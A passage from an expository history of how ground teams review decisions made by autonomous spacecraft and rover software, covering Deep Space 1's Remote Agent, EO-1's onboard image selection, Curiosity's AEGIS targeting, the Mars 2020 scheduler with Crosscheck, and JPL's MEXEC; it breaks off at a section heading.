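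A better reason to go ahead was that the team had prepared for another failure. They had tested a procedure for meeting most of the objectives even if the deadlock came back, and either ground controllers or the spacecraft's fault protection could disable Remote Agent with a single command. If the deadlock had recurred, the experiment would probably have lost some time, while a faulty patch could have caused a problem nobody had planned for.

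The run took place on Friday 21 May, and the deadlock did not recur. Remote Agent handled three simulated failures. It revived a failed electronics unit, recognised that a second fault was in a sensor and not in the device it monitored, and switched to a different set of thrusters when one was stuck off. The team counted every objective as met, but the objectives required only a demonstration of each ability, not a measurement of the program's reliability.

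A real fault also occurred. As Remote Agent was starting the engine, a message about the engine's state was lost before it reached the program. Remote Agent then had a wrong estimate of that state and stopped sending the start-up commands. The error did no harm, and the rest of the run continued. Nine months later, Bernard and colleagues still had not learned why the message was lost.

### What a faithful replay needs

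To repeat a run exactly, a ground team must match five things.

The laboratory copy must run the same software version as the spacecraft, with the same settings. On Pathfinder, whether the priority inversion could occur depended on a single option, priority inheritance. A laboratory copy with that option turned on would not have reproduced the fault, even with otherwise identical code.

The starting state includes the contents of memory, the position of each thread and the locks each thread holds. In the two-thread example, A's choice depends on the count it last read. The Remote Agent team had no convenient way to start from a later state, so they had to run at least six hours of a scenario to test a thruster failure during a turn.

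A replay must use the inputs the program actually received, and the asteroid file shows what happens when it does not. Copying the messages that other software sent may not be enough, because the replay could then deliver the lost engine message, which Remote Agent never received in flight.

A replay on the ground must match the original order and timing of events closely enough to preserve every choice that depends on them. Processor speed can matter even when the software has no threads. Remote Agent's planner had a time limit, and in some tests it ran out of time before finding a plan. A faster computer on the ground might find a plan in time when the spacecraft would not.

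Some programs also make random choices, for example to decide between two equally good plans. They usually generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed produces the same numbers. The replay must therefore use the original seed and draw the numbers in the same order. Random choices do not appear in the accounts of the Pathfinder and Remote Agent faults.

A spacecraft can rarely send all of this. Deep Space 1 was sending about 4 kilobits a second during the experiment. At that rate, sending one copy of the 32 megabytes of memory set aside for Remote Agent would have taken about 18 hours, if the spacecraft sent nothing else.

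### Re-execution and reconstruction

Re-execution, or running the program again, can be exact if all five conditions match, and engineers can test the match by comparing the new run with the telemetry. The Deep Space 1 team fed data from the spacecraft to an identical copy of the planner on the ground. Comparing only the final plans would have been a weak test, since two different searches can end in the same plan. The graph of the planner's search revealed more because it showed the intermediate steps, and it exposed the difference in the asteroid files.

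The team also ran a copy of the diagnosis module on the ground. Telemetry carried only some of the values in the module's model of the spacecraft, and the copy inferred the rest. The accuracy of its inferences depended on the model and the values it received. Another ground tool estimated how far the plan had progressed, but it could not account for missing data packets and was sometimes wrong.

Engineers often use the two methods together. Pathfinder's engineers re-executed the activities, then inferred that the failure they recorded on Earth was the same one that had happened on Mars. The explanation of Remote Agent's deadlock was also a reconstruction, because nobody had a record of the exact order in which the two threads ran. The model checker later proved that the order that would cause the deadlock was possible. The evidence that it had happened was the thread stuck waiting for an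 event that should already have arrived.

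## Reviewing observations the spacecraft chose: EO-1 and AEGIS, 2003 to 2022

In 2003, JPL began testing the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, software on Earth Observing One (EO-1), a satellite that NASA had launched in November 2000. This was NASA's next long trial of autonomy after Remote Agent, which controlled Deep Space 1 for a few days and did not analyse the pictures it took. The EO-1 software could examine an image on board, discard it if it showed nothing of interest, and order another observation. The ground team therefore had to review choices about images it might never receive.

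EO-1 was close enough to Earth for signal delay to be negligible, but according to JPL's accounts, it had only five to eight contact windows a day, each about ten minutes long, and it operated without monitoring from the ground between contacts.

### From one image to the next

The images came from Hyperion, a camera that records 220 bands, or narrow ranges of wavelength. Sherwood, Chien and colleagues explain in *Operational Lessons Learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment* that the onboard analysis programs could use only 12 of these bands, six of them for detecting cloud. Most of the programs sorted pixels with simple thresholds. The volcano program counted pixels that were bright enough in the infrared to suggest hot rock, then compared the count with one from an earlier image. Other programs counted pixels of water, ice, snow and land. Cloud or heavy smoke could make the flood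 program fail.

If the count passed a threshold set by scientists, the analysis program sent a new goal to a planner called CASPER, which worked by repairing the existing schedule. It added the new observation, listed every conflict this caused, changed the plan to remove one of them, and checked again until none remained. A single observation involved more than 78 activities and took about eight minutes to plan on EO-1's slow processor, so CASPER planned the week in outline and only the next 24 hours in detail.

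Like Remote Agent, the software had an executive, SCL, that turned the plan into commands and confirmed that they worked. SCL also checked the satellite's state before sending a command, and EO-1's original flight software could still reject anything dangerous. *Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005) describes how these layers overlapped. The Hyperion camera could overheat if it stayed on for more than 19 minutes. CASPER therefore scheduled a switch-off within that limit, SCL switched the camera off if it ran too long, and the flight software would shut it down if both failed.

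The overlap was less complete in practice. JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* says that spacecraft data reached SCL too slowly for it to make every check, so the team left out several checks on time-critical commands.

The software also had a narrow choice of follow-up observations. Before the analysis ran, the ground team worked out when EO-1 would pass over each target and how it should point, and uplinked the possible observations.

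### Mount Erebus, 7 May 2004

The team chose Mount Erebus, an Antarctic volcano, for one of the first full tests. Erebus reliably had a lava lake, so the reviewers knew beforehand what a correct detection would be (SatNews, 2009).

The teams designed each test about a week ahead and ran it several times on a ground copy of the flight computer. They recorded when each command went out and how many repairs CASPER needed. In one test, EO-1 would photograph Erebus at night and search the image for heat. Depending on the result, it would photograph Erebus again or Stromboli, a volcano in Italy.

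According to Cosmos Observatory, the volcano program detected heat from the lava lake at Erebus as EO-1 passed over on 7 May, and the software scheduled more images. For tests of this kind, EO-1 sent down the analysis result, its choice of follow-up, and a thumbnail showing how the program had classified the pixels, followed by the full image. The team then compared the flight logs with the ground runs, examined each inconsistency and updated the software where necessary. The team counted the Erebus test as a success.

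JPL's *New Software on NASA Spacecraft Monitors Active Volcano* notes that scientists could otherwise take months to learn that a remote volcano was active. The test showed that every step worked, from detection to follow-up. But its target was a lava lake that everyone expected to find, so the test could not show how often the program would miss a fainter eruption.

### Changing goals and models between contacts

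In routine use, scientists chose observations and set the analysis parameters through a web page, which converted their choices into goals for CASPER. According to Rabideau, Chien and colleagues in *Mission Operations with Autonomy*, the team then tested the goals on the ground, sent them to the spacecraft, and checked the returned telemetry and images. A scientist who thought a threshold was too strict could therefore change it in a later set of goals.

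In its telemetry, CASPER listed the types of conflict it had met, the changes it had made to the plan, and any difference between the satellite's expected and actual state. The software also kept fuller logs on board, which the team downlinked when it needed them.

Flight data exposed errors in the team's model of the satellite. Hyperion and EO-1's other camera received their start commands several seconds late, a serious delay when an observation lasted eight seconds. The ground copy had no cameras attached, so tests had not revealed the delay. After more flights showed the same problem, the team changed the model so that the commands went out earlier.

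The logs needed to investigate a fault were sometimes lost. On 19 November 2003, the processor running the new software reset during an observation. The satellite then cut the processor's power, which erased the logs. The team could not reproduce the fault on the ground but found a likely cause by reading the code. The processor would reset if a memory-checking task did not run every eight seconds, and the new software had added a higher-priority task that could delay it. The engineers decided that a missed memory check did not need to trigger a reset and changed the flight software.

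### What went wrong

By July 2005, JPL had counted about 25 anomalies in 22 months, four of which cost observations. The most common cause was an incorrect model of the spacecraft. Four cases show how the ground team found and corrected faults:

| Date | What the team noticed | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2004 | EO-1 had not analysed its image of Prudhoe Bay, Alaska | A timing bug made SCL record a successful step as a failure | The team suggested checking more than one record |
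| Mid-July 2004 | A scheduled downlink did not start | SCL required a correct voltage before switching on the radio, but the reading was valid only once the radio was on | The team removed the rule |
| 31 January 2005 | EO-1 skipped a contact | Operators had switched the radio on by hand hours earlier, which conflicted with CASPER's plan | The team removed the rule |
| 21 February 2005 | No images arrived | CASPER mishandled two overlapping observations, then kept deleting later ones | The team patched the planner |

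In the Prudhoe Bay case, SCL blocked the first analysis, and CASPER removed a second one scheduled an hour later. Both layers worked as designed, but their responses were unnecessary because both relied on the same false record. Having several layers of checking gives little protection when they all share a bad input.

During the July fault, SCL also blocked a command to erase the stored images, because the downlink had not finished. That gave operators time to start the downlink by hand and recover the images.

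The February fault caused the loss of 11 observations. The team found the cause by replaying CASPER's telemetry and wrote a patch meant to prevent a repeat. Overlapping observations caused a problem again in June, when CASPER scheduled the instrument covers to open but not to close. SCL closed the covers before turning the satellite, and the team patched CASPER a second time.

Two of the four responses in the table removed a rule. The team judged that dropping the January rule posed no risk to the spacecraft, but admitted that this was "not ideal". Late review can loosen a system's limits as well as tighten them. A rule that blocks good actions is easier to notice than a missing rule that has not yet been needed.

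### How the software gained authority

In July 2003, the team ran CASPER on the ground, where people could inspect its commands, and EO-1's original software carried them out. CASPER ran simple goals on board that October. In January 2004, it planned and carried out complete observations, which took several hours and therefore ran mostly "in the blind", as Rabideau and colleagues put it. The software first chose a follow-up observation in March 2004 and completed its 20 required tests in May.

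EO-1's managers adopted the software as the main operations system in November 2004, and it ran around the clock from January 2005. The mission's yearly cost fell from $3.6 million to $1.6 million, and JPL credits the software with about half the saving. By the end of its run in 2017, the software had acquired more than 67,000 images and issued about three million commands, according to NASA's *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb*.

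By 2017, alerts from other satellites could also trigger EO-1's observations. When a fissure opened at Ethiopia's Erta Ale volcano that January, scientists asked for pictures and found that EO-1 was already collecting them. TerraDaily's *AI Helps Capture a Volcano's Changing Lava Lake* reports that another satellite had detected the activity and software had ordered the observation. The scientists' review therefore began with finished images that the software had ordered before they made their request.

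### How AEGIS picks a rock

Mars rovers also choose some of their own observations. After a drive, JPL's AEGIS software (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) can pick nearby rocks to observe before scientists have seen them. JPL uploaded it to the Opportunity rover in 2010, and Curiosity has used it routinely since May 2016.

On Curiosity, AEGIS aims ChemCam, an instrument that fires a laser at a rock and uses the light from the vaporised material to measure its composition. It works in five steps:

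1. The rover photographs its surroundings with its navigation camera.
2. AEGIS looks for edges in the image and traces outlines around possible targets.
3. It measures properties of each candidate, such as size, brightness and shape.
4. It removes candidates that fail limits set in advance, for example because they are too small or out of range.
5. It ranks the rest by the scientists' preferences and points ChemCam at the best.

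Suppose scientists give brightness a weight of 0.7 and size a weight of 0.3, each measured from 0 to 1. A small, bright rock with values of 0.9 and 0.3 scores 0.72. A large, duller rock with values of 0.5 and 1.0 scores 0.65, so AEGIS picks the small one. If the scientists swap the weights, the scores become 0.48 and 0.85, and AEGIS picks the large one. The formula and numbers are invented, but they show why a reviewer who dislikes a pick should check the scientists' preferences before looking for a fault in the software.

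In a second mode, AEGIS corrects the aim set by people. Government Executive (2017) gives the example of a narrow mineral vein, which ChemCam could miss if commands from Earth were off by a pixel or two.

JPL's *Autonomous Selection of a Rover's Laser Target on Mars* shows one of AEGIS's early targets. On 14 July 2016, Curiosity drove about 13 metres and took a navigation picture a few minutes later. AEGIS chose a target in the picture and pointed ChemCam at it. Scientists still selected most ChemCam targets themselves, so a poor pick would waste some time and power, but they could still choose another rock once the picture reached Earth.

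### Compared with aiming blind

Francis and colleagues (2017) report in *AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* that, over the last 2.5 kilometres of driving into unexplored terrain, AEGIS selected the kind of material scientists most wanted more than 93% of the time. The expected rate without intelligent targeting was about 24%. Every observation also successfully measured composition.

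Chance alone would almost never raise a 24% success rate to 93% over this many observations. *Laser Targeting AI Yields More Mars Science* (2017) reports 54 uses of AEGIS with ChemCam in roughly the first year, and the conclusion holds even if only half of those fell within the 2.5 kilometres.

But the 24% is the expected rate for a rover that cannot choose its target. The comparison supports using AEGIS when the alternative is a blind shot, but it does not show whether a geologist looking at the same picture would have chosen a better rock. AEGIS was also tested on choosing the right kind of material, which is easier than choosing the best example of it. Francis was the lead system engineer for AEGIS, so this was not an outside evaluation.

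By 2017, NASA had scheduled AEGIS for its next rover, Perseverance. The rover's team first used it in 2022, to aim SuperCam, the successor to ChemCam. Curiosity's 93% success rate may not hold on Perseverance, because the rate depends on the terrain and on what scientists ask for.

### The images nobody sees

AEGIS has an advantage for reviewers because the navigation picture sent to Earth can still show the rocks it rejected. Published examples outline rejected candidates in blue and retained ones in red. A geologist can disagree with the ranking or spot a rock that the software failed to outline, but the composition of any rock that ChemCam did not measure remains unknown.

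On EO-1, a rejected image could be lost entirely. Sherwood and colleagues report that the spacecraft acquired 97,350 megabytes of volcano, ice and flood data, and that its software returned 837 megabytes, less than 1%. They describe this as a more than hundredfold increase in science return per unit of data sent down. That figure measures how much data the software left out, and it measures scientific value only if the other 99% contained almost nothing useful. Reviewers who received only the 837 megabytes could not check whether it did.

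Reviewers can use the selected images to measure precision, the share that show the event. NASA reports that more than 35% of the images triggered by volcano alerts showed active heat, over 100 times the rate for a satellite that monitors everywhere. Reviewers also need recall, the share of all real events that the system caught, which they can't measure from the selected images alone. A detector with a very high threshold could have perfect precision and miss most eruptions. If it reports nothing for a month, reviewers can't tell from that whether the volcanoes were quiet or the detector was broken.

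The remedy is to send down some rejected images, chosen at random. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 images and keeps 50, of which 40 show eruptions. Its precision is 80%. The team asks for a random 95 of the 950 rejected images, one in ten, and finds eruptions in two of them. Each find stands for about ten images, so the estimate is 20 missed eruptions:

estimated recall = 40 ÷ (40 + 20) = 67%

The estimate is rough because it rests on only two finds. The detector could plausibly have missed anywhere from 2 to about 70 eruptions, which would put recall between 95% and 36%. Even finding none in the sample would not prove that the detector missed none. If 30 eruptions were among the 950 images, a one-in-ten sample would include none of them about 4% of the time.

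Scores help the team choose which images to download when the downlink is limited. A hot-pixel count takes only a few bytes, so the spacecraft can send one for every image, kept or rejected. The team can then see how many images fell just below the threshold and how many more a lower threshold would have kept. It can sample those borderline images heavily and the rest lightly. If it samples half of the borderline images and one in 40 of the others, each missed event it finds counts as two in the first group and as 40 in the second. The light sample is still necessary because the worst misses may be eruptions that the detector scored very low.

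Thumbnails take up more data than scores but show more. EO-1's operators could guarantee room for 20 kilobytes of summary data at each contact, while Rabideau and colleagues put a typical full scene at about five gigabits, which is more than 30,000 such summaries. A thumbnail of classified pixels shows only how the program classified the scene, so a reviewer looking for mistakes needs a reduced copy of the original image. That copy will usually show that a scene was cloudy, but a volcanic vent that fills one pixel can vanish when the software averages it with 99 cold neighbours.

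JPL used a form of this check during EO-1's cloud tests. It replaced the command to delete a cloudy image with a dummy command, so telemetry recorded the decision to delete but the image still came down for people to inspect. The method gives direct evidence about rejected data, but JPL required only five tests of discarding data and chose the scenes by hand. Even five correct decisions would not rule out a high error rate, because a program that was wrong 45% of the time would get five in a row right about once in 20 attempts.

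## Recomputing why a scheduler chose as it did, 2017 to 2021

When EO-1's software discarded an image, reviewers often could not tell what they had lost. A scheduler's rejections are easier to review because the ground team wrote the list of activities the scheduler chose from. The team can see which activity the scheduler dropped and recompute the choice.

*Prototyping an Onboard Scheduler for the Mars 2020 Rover* (Rabideau and Benowitz, 2017) describes an early version of the software that now schedules Perseverance's daily activities. Researchers call it a scheduler because people supply the activities and the software mainly decides which ones fit and when they start. JPL also built Copilot, a ground scheduler with the same core algorithm, and Crosscheck, a tool for explaining Copilot's results.

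### How the scheduler fills a sol

The ground team sends up a plan file, which JPL expected to contain a few hundred activities. For each activity, the file gives a priority, an expected duration, one or more periods in which it may start, and the rates at which it uses energy and produces data. The file also lists any hardware that the activity can't share, any other activities that must succeed first, and the parts of the rover that need heating. The scheduler then works as follows:

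1. It reads the rover's current state, including the battery charge, the stored data and the activities already finished.
2. It sorts the remaining activities by priority and takes the first.
3. For each constraint, such as the permitted start period or the need for a free robotic arm, it finds the times at which the activity could run.
4. It keeps only the times that satisfy all these constraints.
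5. It adds the heating and the waking time that the activity would need, then checks whether the battery can supply them.
6. If a possible time remains, it places the activity there and updates its forecast of energy, data and hardware use. If none remains, it drops the activity for this run.
7. It takes the next activity and repeats steps 3 to 6.

The 2017 prototype chose the earliest possible start. Later versions chose the one closest to a preferred time set by the ground team.

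Step 5 is the hardest because the energy an activity uses depends on when it runs. A camera mast needs more heating in the cold early morning than at midday. An activity scheduled while the rover is already awake needs no extra waking time, but one scheduled during a nap may use energy to wake the rover and cut short its recharging.

Within a run, the scheduler does not backtrack, meaning that it never moves or removes an activity it has already placed. JPL accepted this restriction because Perseverance's computer is slow and has many other jobs. According to Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020), in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, the scheduler has several thousand times less computing power available than a typical laptop. They estimated that a run would take about a minute even without backtracking. The next run can start afresh, so the scheduler may find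 room in the afternoon for an activity it left out in the morning.

### What a priority means

The priority order partly reflects importance. The team marks the activities it fully expects to run as mandatory and the others as optional, and every optional activity ranks below every mandatory one. But among mandatory activities, a priority may only set the order in which the scheduler considers them. If drilling must follow an arm movement, the arm movement needs the higher priority. Otherwise the scheduler would consider the drilling before the arm movement was in the schedule, and would drop the drilling.

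Chi, Agrawal and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Parameters for Uncertain Execution and Rescheduling Robustness*, used simulation to set the priorities. Their program simulated each sol ten times, with activities running shorter or longer than expected. It raised the priority of any activity that failed to run, or moved other activities' preferred times out of its way, and then tried again. In tests on variations of expected Perseverance plans, each with 20 to 40 activities, this method lost fewer activities than several fixed methods, including one that copied the order of activities from a human expert's schedule.

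Gaines, Chien and colleagues still described the simulation method as a prototype in *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (April 2022). But the method shows that an activity may have a high priority only because it was hard to fit in, so a reviewer who sees A ranked above B in a log can't conclude that anyone thought A was worth more.

### How Crosscheck explains a dropped activity

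Crosscheck shows the schedule after each placement. The user sees the activities already placed, those still waiting and those that failed, along with graphs of energy use and peak power. For a failed activity, the tool also computes when the activity stopped fitting and which constraints kept it out.

Crosscheck finds the point of failure by rerunning the scheduler on shorter lists. Suppose a panorama ranked 40th in priority fails to get scheduled. Crosscheck first tries it right after the top 20 activities. If it fits, a later activity must be blocking it, so the next trial uses the top 30. Crosscheck halves the range each time and finds the point in about six runs. If the panorama fits after the 27th activity but not after the 28th, the 28th directly conflicts with it. The user can ignore everything ranked below the 28th, since changes there would not make room for the panorama.

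Dependencies between activities could mislead this search. For example, an activity may need the drill stowed, and any of several earlier activities might stow it. Crosscheck leaves that requirement out of a trial until all those earlier activities are on the list. Otherwise, it could report a conflict that exists only because some of them were missing from the list.

Next, the tool looks for the smallest set of constraints that cannot all hold at once. It tests each constraint alone, then every pair, then every group of three. In an invented case, a half-hour observation has three constraints:

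- Its permitted period is 9:00 to 11:00.
- The camera is free from 10:00 to 12:00.
- The relay schedule allows it from 9:00 to 10:00 and from 11:00 to 12:00.

Any two of these constraints leave an hour in common, but all three leave none, so a user who checked them in pairs would find no conflict. In realistic plans, Agrawal and colleagues never needed a group of more than three constraints.

Energy shortages are harder to trace to one activity because everything that ran earlier drew on the same battery. Crosscheck therefore lists the energy users up to a chosen time, largest first. In one sample plan, the three largest were heating for the drive system, the arm and the mast, at about 232, 162 and 19 watt-hours. The scheduler had added all three to prepare for activities that people had requested. The list could mislead because it included activities that ran before the battery was last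 full, which could not have caused a later shortage. The developers planned to remove them.

*Ground-Based Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover* (Yelamanchili, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) lists three ways to make room for an activity the scheduler failed to place. The user can change the constraints of that activity, of the activity in direct conflict with it, or of an activity placed even earlier. Many such changes are unrealistic because a science planner can't, for example, reschedule a relay pass or give the rover a second arm. The usual remedy is therefore to widen or move the period in which the failed activity may start. Crosscheck showed users which constraints blocked the activity, but in 2020 it did not yet propose new values for them.

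The developers tested Crosscheck with science planners every week. They report that users could usually tell what to change from its short notes, though terms such as "valid intervals" confused people with no background in scheduling. They give no error rates and no comparison with planners working without the tool.

*Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team was using Copilot and Crosscheck in daily operations by March 2021. The onboard scheduler was still in development, so Crosscheck explained choices made on Earth before uplink. Its developers intended to apply the same analysis later to records of what the rover had done.

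### One log entry and three possible findings

Suppose a rover has 100 Wh to use in an evening, three activities compete for it, and energy is the only constraint that matters. The scientists have given each activity a value, but the scheduler does not use these values.

| Activity, in priority order | Energy needed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 Wh | 10 |
| B | 50 Wh | 8 |
| C | 45 Wh | 7 |

The scheduler places A, which leaves 40 Wh. Neither B nor C fits, so it drops both and logs a lack of energy as the reason.

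The reviewer first recomputes the choice from the logged inputs. The rule again selects A alone, so the scheduler followed its policy, and the logged reason produces the logged choice. This test works because the rule is explicit and anyone can rerun it, which is not true of the reasons a language model gives for its choices.

The reviewer then checks whether the battery really held 100 Wh. In JPL's design, the scheduler gets this figure from software that uses several hardware measurements to estimate the charge. If later readings show that the battery held 110 Wh, A and B would both have fitted, and the rover lost B because the estimate was too low. The team should then correct the battery model, because changing the priorities instead would leave in place a bad estimate that could cause another loss.

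If the battery did hold 100 Wh, the reviewer can look for a better choice. B and C together need 95 Wh and have a total value of 15, compared with 10 for A. The scheduler applied its priority rule correctly to accurate inputs and still missed the more valuable pair, so the rule may be wrong.

That last finding holds only if the team accepts that the values add up. They do not add up under a strict priority, which puts A before any number of lower activities. If A is a check on a failing wheel motor, the team might refuse to give it up for any number of photographs. Values can also fail to add up when activities overlap. If B and C photograph the same cliff, the pair might be worth only 9, and A would be the better choice.

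| What the reviewer finds | What it calls for |
|---|---|
| The battery held 100 Wh, and the team wants A before any combination of the others | No change |
| The battery held 110 Wh | A corrected battery model |
| The battery held 100 Wh, and the team agrees that B and C together are worth more than A | A revised policy |

Some planners start from values instead of an order. *Strategies to Improve Goal Selection in Satisficing Oversubscription Planning* (García Olaya, Riddle and Barley) studies planners that cannot achieve every goal within a fixed budget and so look for the plan with the highest utility. Given the values in this example and told to add them, such a planner should choose B and C, but the team would still have to decide whether adding the values was right.

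### Testing a new priority order

If the team decides that B and C were the better choice, it can move B ahead of A. At 100 Wh, the scheduler would then place B, find that A no longer fits, and place C. The battery will not hold exactly 100 Wh every evening, so the team should also test the new order at other levels.

| Energy available | Order A, B, C | Order B, A, C | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
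| 50 to 59 Wh | B (8) | B (8) | 8 |
| 60 to 94 Wh | A (10) | B (8) | 10 |
| 95 to 104 Wh | A (10) | B and C (15) | 15 |
| 105 to 109 Wh | A and C (17) | B and C (15) | 17 |
| 110 to 154 Wh | A and B (18) | A and B (18) | 18 |

The old order gives the highest total at every battery level except between 95 and 104 Wh. The new order gains 5 points in that range but loses 2 points in each of two others. If the battery holds either 90 or 100 Wh each evening, the new order gives a higher average total only if the battery holds 100 Wh on more than two evenings in seven. A team that revised the order after one disappointing evening could easily lower the average total.

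No fixed order gives the highest total at both 90 and 100 Wh. At 90 Wh, A must come first because B or C would otherwise take energy that A needs. At 100 Wh, putting A first leaves too little energy for either B or C.

JPL's scheduler has a feature that would help here. The team can group alternatives, and the scheduler runs at most one of them, falling back on a less demanding one if the most demanding does not fit. If the team combined B and C into a single 95 Wh activity and grouped it with A, the rover would choose the pair with 100 Wh available and A with 90 Wh. With 105 Wh or more, though, the group would give a lower total than the old order, because the rover would never run A alongside B or C.

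The simulation method that Chi and colleagues tested scores a plan mainly by how many activities run, so it would not determine what the team values. In this example, it would score running B and C above running A alone, even if A were worth 100.

### Changing one thing and running it again

In a counterfactual rerun, the reviewer changes the policy or a recorded input, such as the battery charge, and runs the scheduler again to see what difference the change makes.

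Reviewers often want to know why the scheduler chose one activity over another. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) answers such questions by adding a constraint that forces the alternative, making a new plan and comparing it with the original. A user might ask why the planner used an action at all, why it put one action before another, or why it left an action out of a certain period. To learn why the scheduler chose A instead of B and C, a reviewer could forbid A. The rerun would place B and C with 5 Wh to spare, which shows that B and C were possible together and that A's place in the order kept them out.

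The survey *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) also covers methods that assume the user misunderstands the system and look for the smallest correction that would lead the user to expect its plan. A scientist surprised to lose B might need to learn only one fact, such as that A used 60 Wh.

Several different changes can each explain why the scheduler dropped B. It would have run B if any one of these had been true:

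- The battery held 110 Wh instead of 100.
- A needed 50 Wh instead of 60.
- B needed 40 Wh instead of 50.
- B could have waited until the battery had gained another 10 Wh.
- B ranked above A.

B was 10 Wh short in the original run, and each of the first four changes closes that gap. A combination, such as 5 Wh more in the battery and 5 Wh less for A, would also close it. The fifth change leaves the shortage in place, but A goes without enough energy instead of B. Removing C would not help B, because the scheduler considers C after B.

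The reruns show that each change would have been enough, but not which one corrects a real mistake. If current readings show that A drew only 50 Wh, the second change corrects an error in the model. If every energy figure was accurate, the first three changes rest on false figures, and the team can only give B more time or a higher priority. A tool that reports a single explanation can lead the team to consider only one repair. Crosscheck's energy list, for example, would put A at the top because A used the most energy, even if the error was in the battery estimate.

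An explanation may also hold only over a narrow range. C was 5 Wh short, and with 105 Wh the scheduler would have run it after A. With 110 Wh, however, B would have used the energy left after A, and C would again have been dropped. A scientist who asked for "at least 5 Wh more" could therefore receive 10 Wh and still not get C scheduled.

Counterfactual reruns become less certain when they cover a whole sol. Chi and colleagues expected the scheduler to run about 15 times a sol, with each run starting from the results of finished activities. If the reviewer's change lets B run, the reviewer has to assume how long B would have taken on Mars. Past predictions of duration were often poor. Agrawal and colleagues cite Curiosity data in which activities took 28% less time on average than planned. Recomputing one recorded run needs no such assumption, because the reviewer uses the state the scheduler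 started from.

### Correct choices that nobody wanted

Rabideau and Benowitz acknowledge that their algorithm can leave out an activity unnecessarily. In their example, activity A can run at any time, B can start only at time zero, and the two cannot run together. A has the higher priority, so the scheduler places it first, at the earliest opportunity, which is time zero. It then cannot schedule B. If it had placed A after B, both would have run.

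Recomputation would confirm that the scheduler followed its rule at every step. The evidence against the policy is stronger here than in the 100 Wh example, because nobody has to compare values. A team that asked for both activities would rather have both than A alone. The team could fix the problem by ranking B first or, in later versions, by giving A a later preferred start.

The schedule without B would still have met JPL's requirements, which the engineers had deliberately kept loose. The scheduler had only to take activities in priority order and avoid breaking a constraint. It did not have to find the best schedule, fit in as many activities as possible or even place every mandatory one. A reviewer who checks a schedule against only those requirements will approve one that the scientists would reject.

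Even the logged reason can sometimes be misleading. *Scheduling with Complex Consumptive Resources for a Planetary Rover* (2020) describes Probe, the energy check that JPL then planned to use in flight. For each period in which an activity might start, Probe tested only the moment closest to the preferred time. It would not accept a start that broke the battery limit, but it could reject an activity when a start a few minutes earlier or later would have worked. The log would then record a lack of energy as the reason, and recomputing with Probe would give the same answer.

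A reviewer could detect this by rerunning the case with a more thorough check. JPL's engineers ran one, called Linear, on a ground copy of the scheduler. Over complete schedules, the scheduler placed similar numbers of activities with Linear and with Probe, but Linear roughly doubled the total computing time. Probe was therefore a reasonable choice for a slow flight computer, even though it could occasionally reject an activity for which there was room.

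To judge the rule itself, reviewers need to know what the team wanted, and the plan file contains only part of that. JPL's engineers debated whether the rover should sort activities by their dependencies on board, but left the job to the ground because the rover's order might conflict with the team's intentions. The rover therefore receives the finished order without the reasons behind it. If the scientists write down before uplink that A must come before everything else, a reviewer can later tell whether B and C were sacrificed deliberately or lost by an accident of the ranking. Without such a note, the reviewer has to ask people who already know what the rover lost, and that knowledge may influence their answer.

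## Reconstructing decisions from partial telemetry, 2021 to 2024

Crosscheck could explain a dropped activity because the ground team had every input to the choice. A spacecraft at Neptune would have too slow a link to send all those inputs to Earth. JPL therefore set up a research project, scheduled for its 2020 to 2023 fiscal years, on how a ground team could work out an autonomous spacecraft's decisions from the data it received.

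Castano and colleagues wrote eight scenarios for the hypothetical Neptune mission described earlier. Its spacecraft makes several close passes of the moon Triton, carrying two cameras, a spectrometer and an instrument that measures charged particles. In one scenario, a camera resets while the spacecraft is mapping Triton, and the software has to check that the camera still works and then map as much of the moon as it can in the time left. In another, the spacecraft draws more power than expected during an engine burn. The fault software interrupts a picture to save power, and the planner reschedules the picture for later.

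### Why there are many acceptable outcomes

A spacecraft given goals instead of a timed sequence can produce many acceptable results. In the Neptune mission, a plume may or may not appear, the camera may or may not reset, and Neptune's magnetic field may be active or calm. These three events give eight kinds of flyby, not counting differences in how long activities take.

The events also affect one another's consequences. In one scenario, the software keeps detailed particle readings when the magnetic field is active and coarse ones when it is calm. An active field therefore leaves less storage for pictures, so the planner may drop one of Triton. An operator who knew only that the picture was missing might suspect the camera.

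*Operations for Autonomy* (2023), a JPL poster on the project's results, concludes that operators must replace "nominal", their usual word for behaviour that goes to plan, with "in family". A run is in family if it resembles the runs simulated beforehand, so the value of this test depends on how good the simulations are.

### How MEXEC turns goals into actions

The simulated spacecraft used MEXEC, JPL's general-purpose software for planning and carrying out activities on board. According to *MEXEC* (Troesch, Mirza and colleagues, 2020), the ground team sends up a task network instead of a sequence. Each task has a command, a priority, the conditions it needs, and the effects it should have. A task can also include a contingency for the planner to use if the task fails.

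MEXEC tracks each relevant quantity, such as battery charge or free storage, on a timeline that runs into the future. The planner searches for a time when a task's conditions hold and its effects would not disrupt any task already scheduled. Shortly before the start time, it passes the task to the executive, which checks the conditions against the latest readings and sends the command. If a condition fails or the command gets no reply in time, the executive marks the task as failed and reports the failure to the planner.

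A test on a ground copy of ASTERIA, a small space telescope in Earth orbit, shows how this works. Outside forces gradually built up momentum in the telescope's steering wheels, and too much of it would put the spacecraft into safe mode. The engineers added a monitoring task with a lower momentum limit, and made every observation depend on that task. When momentum passed the limit, MEXEC responded in four steps:

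1. The monitoring task failed.
2. The executive immediately sent commands to shed the momentum.
3. The executive skipped any observations that were about to start, and the planner took the rest off the schedule.
4. Once momentum had fallen far enough, the planner scheduled a new monitoring task and resumed the observations.

This happened four times in the test, and the simulated spacecraft never entered safe mode. The telemetry from such a day would contain a string of failed and skipped tasks, even though the software had worked as its designers wanted.

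ASTERIA stopped communicating before the team could try this in orbit. MEXEC had controlled observations on the spacecraft from 4 to 20 September 2019, with targets including New York City and the asteroid Vesta. But it only reproduced ASTERIA's ordinary sequences, with each task waiting for the one before it, and Troesch and colleagues say that this left most of its abilities unused. Later JPL papers call MEXEC "flight-proven", but the flight showed only that it could run on a spacecraft, not that it could replan on one.

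### Thousands of predicts

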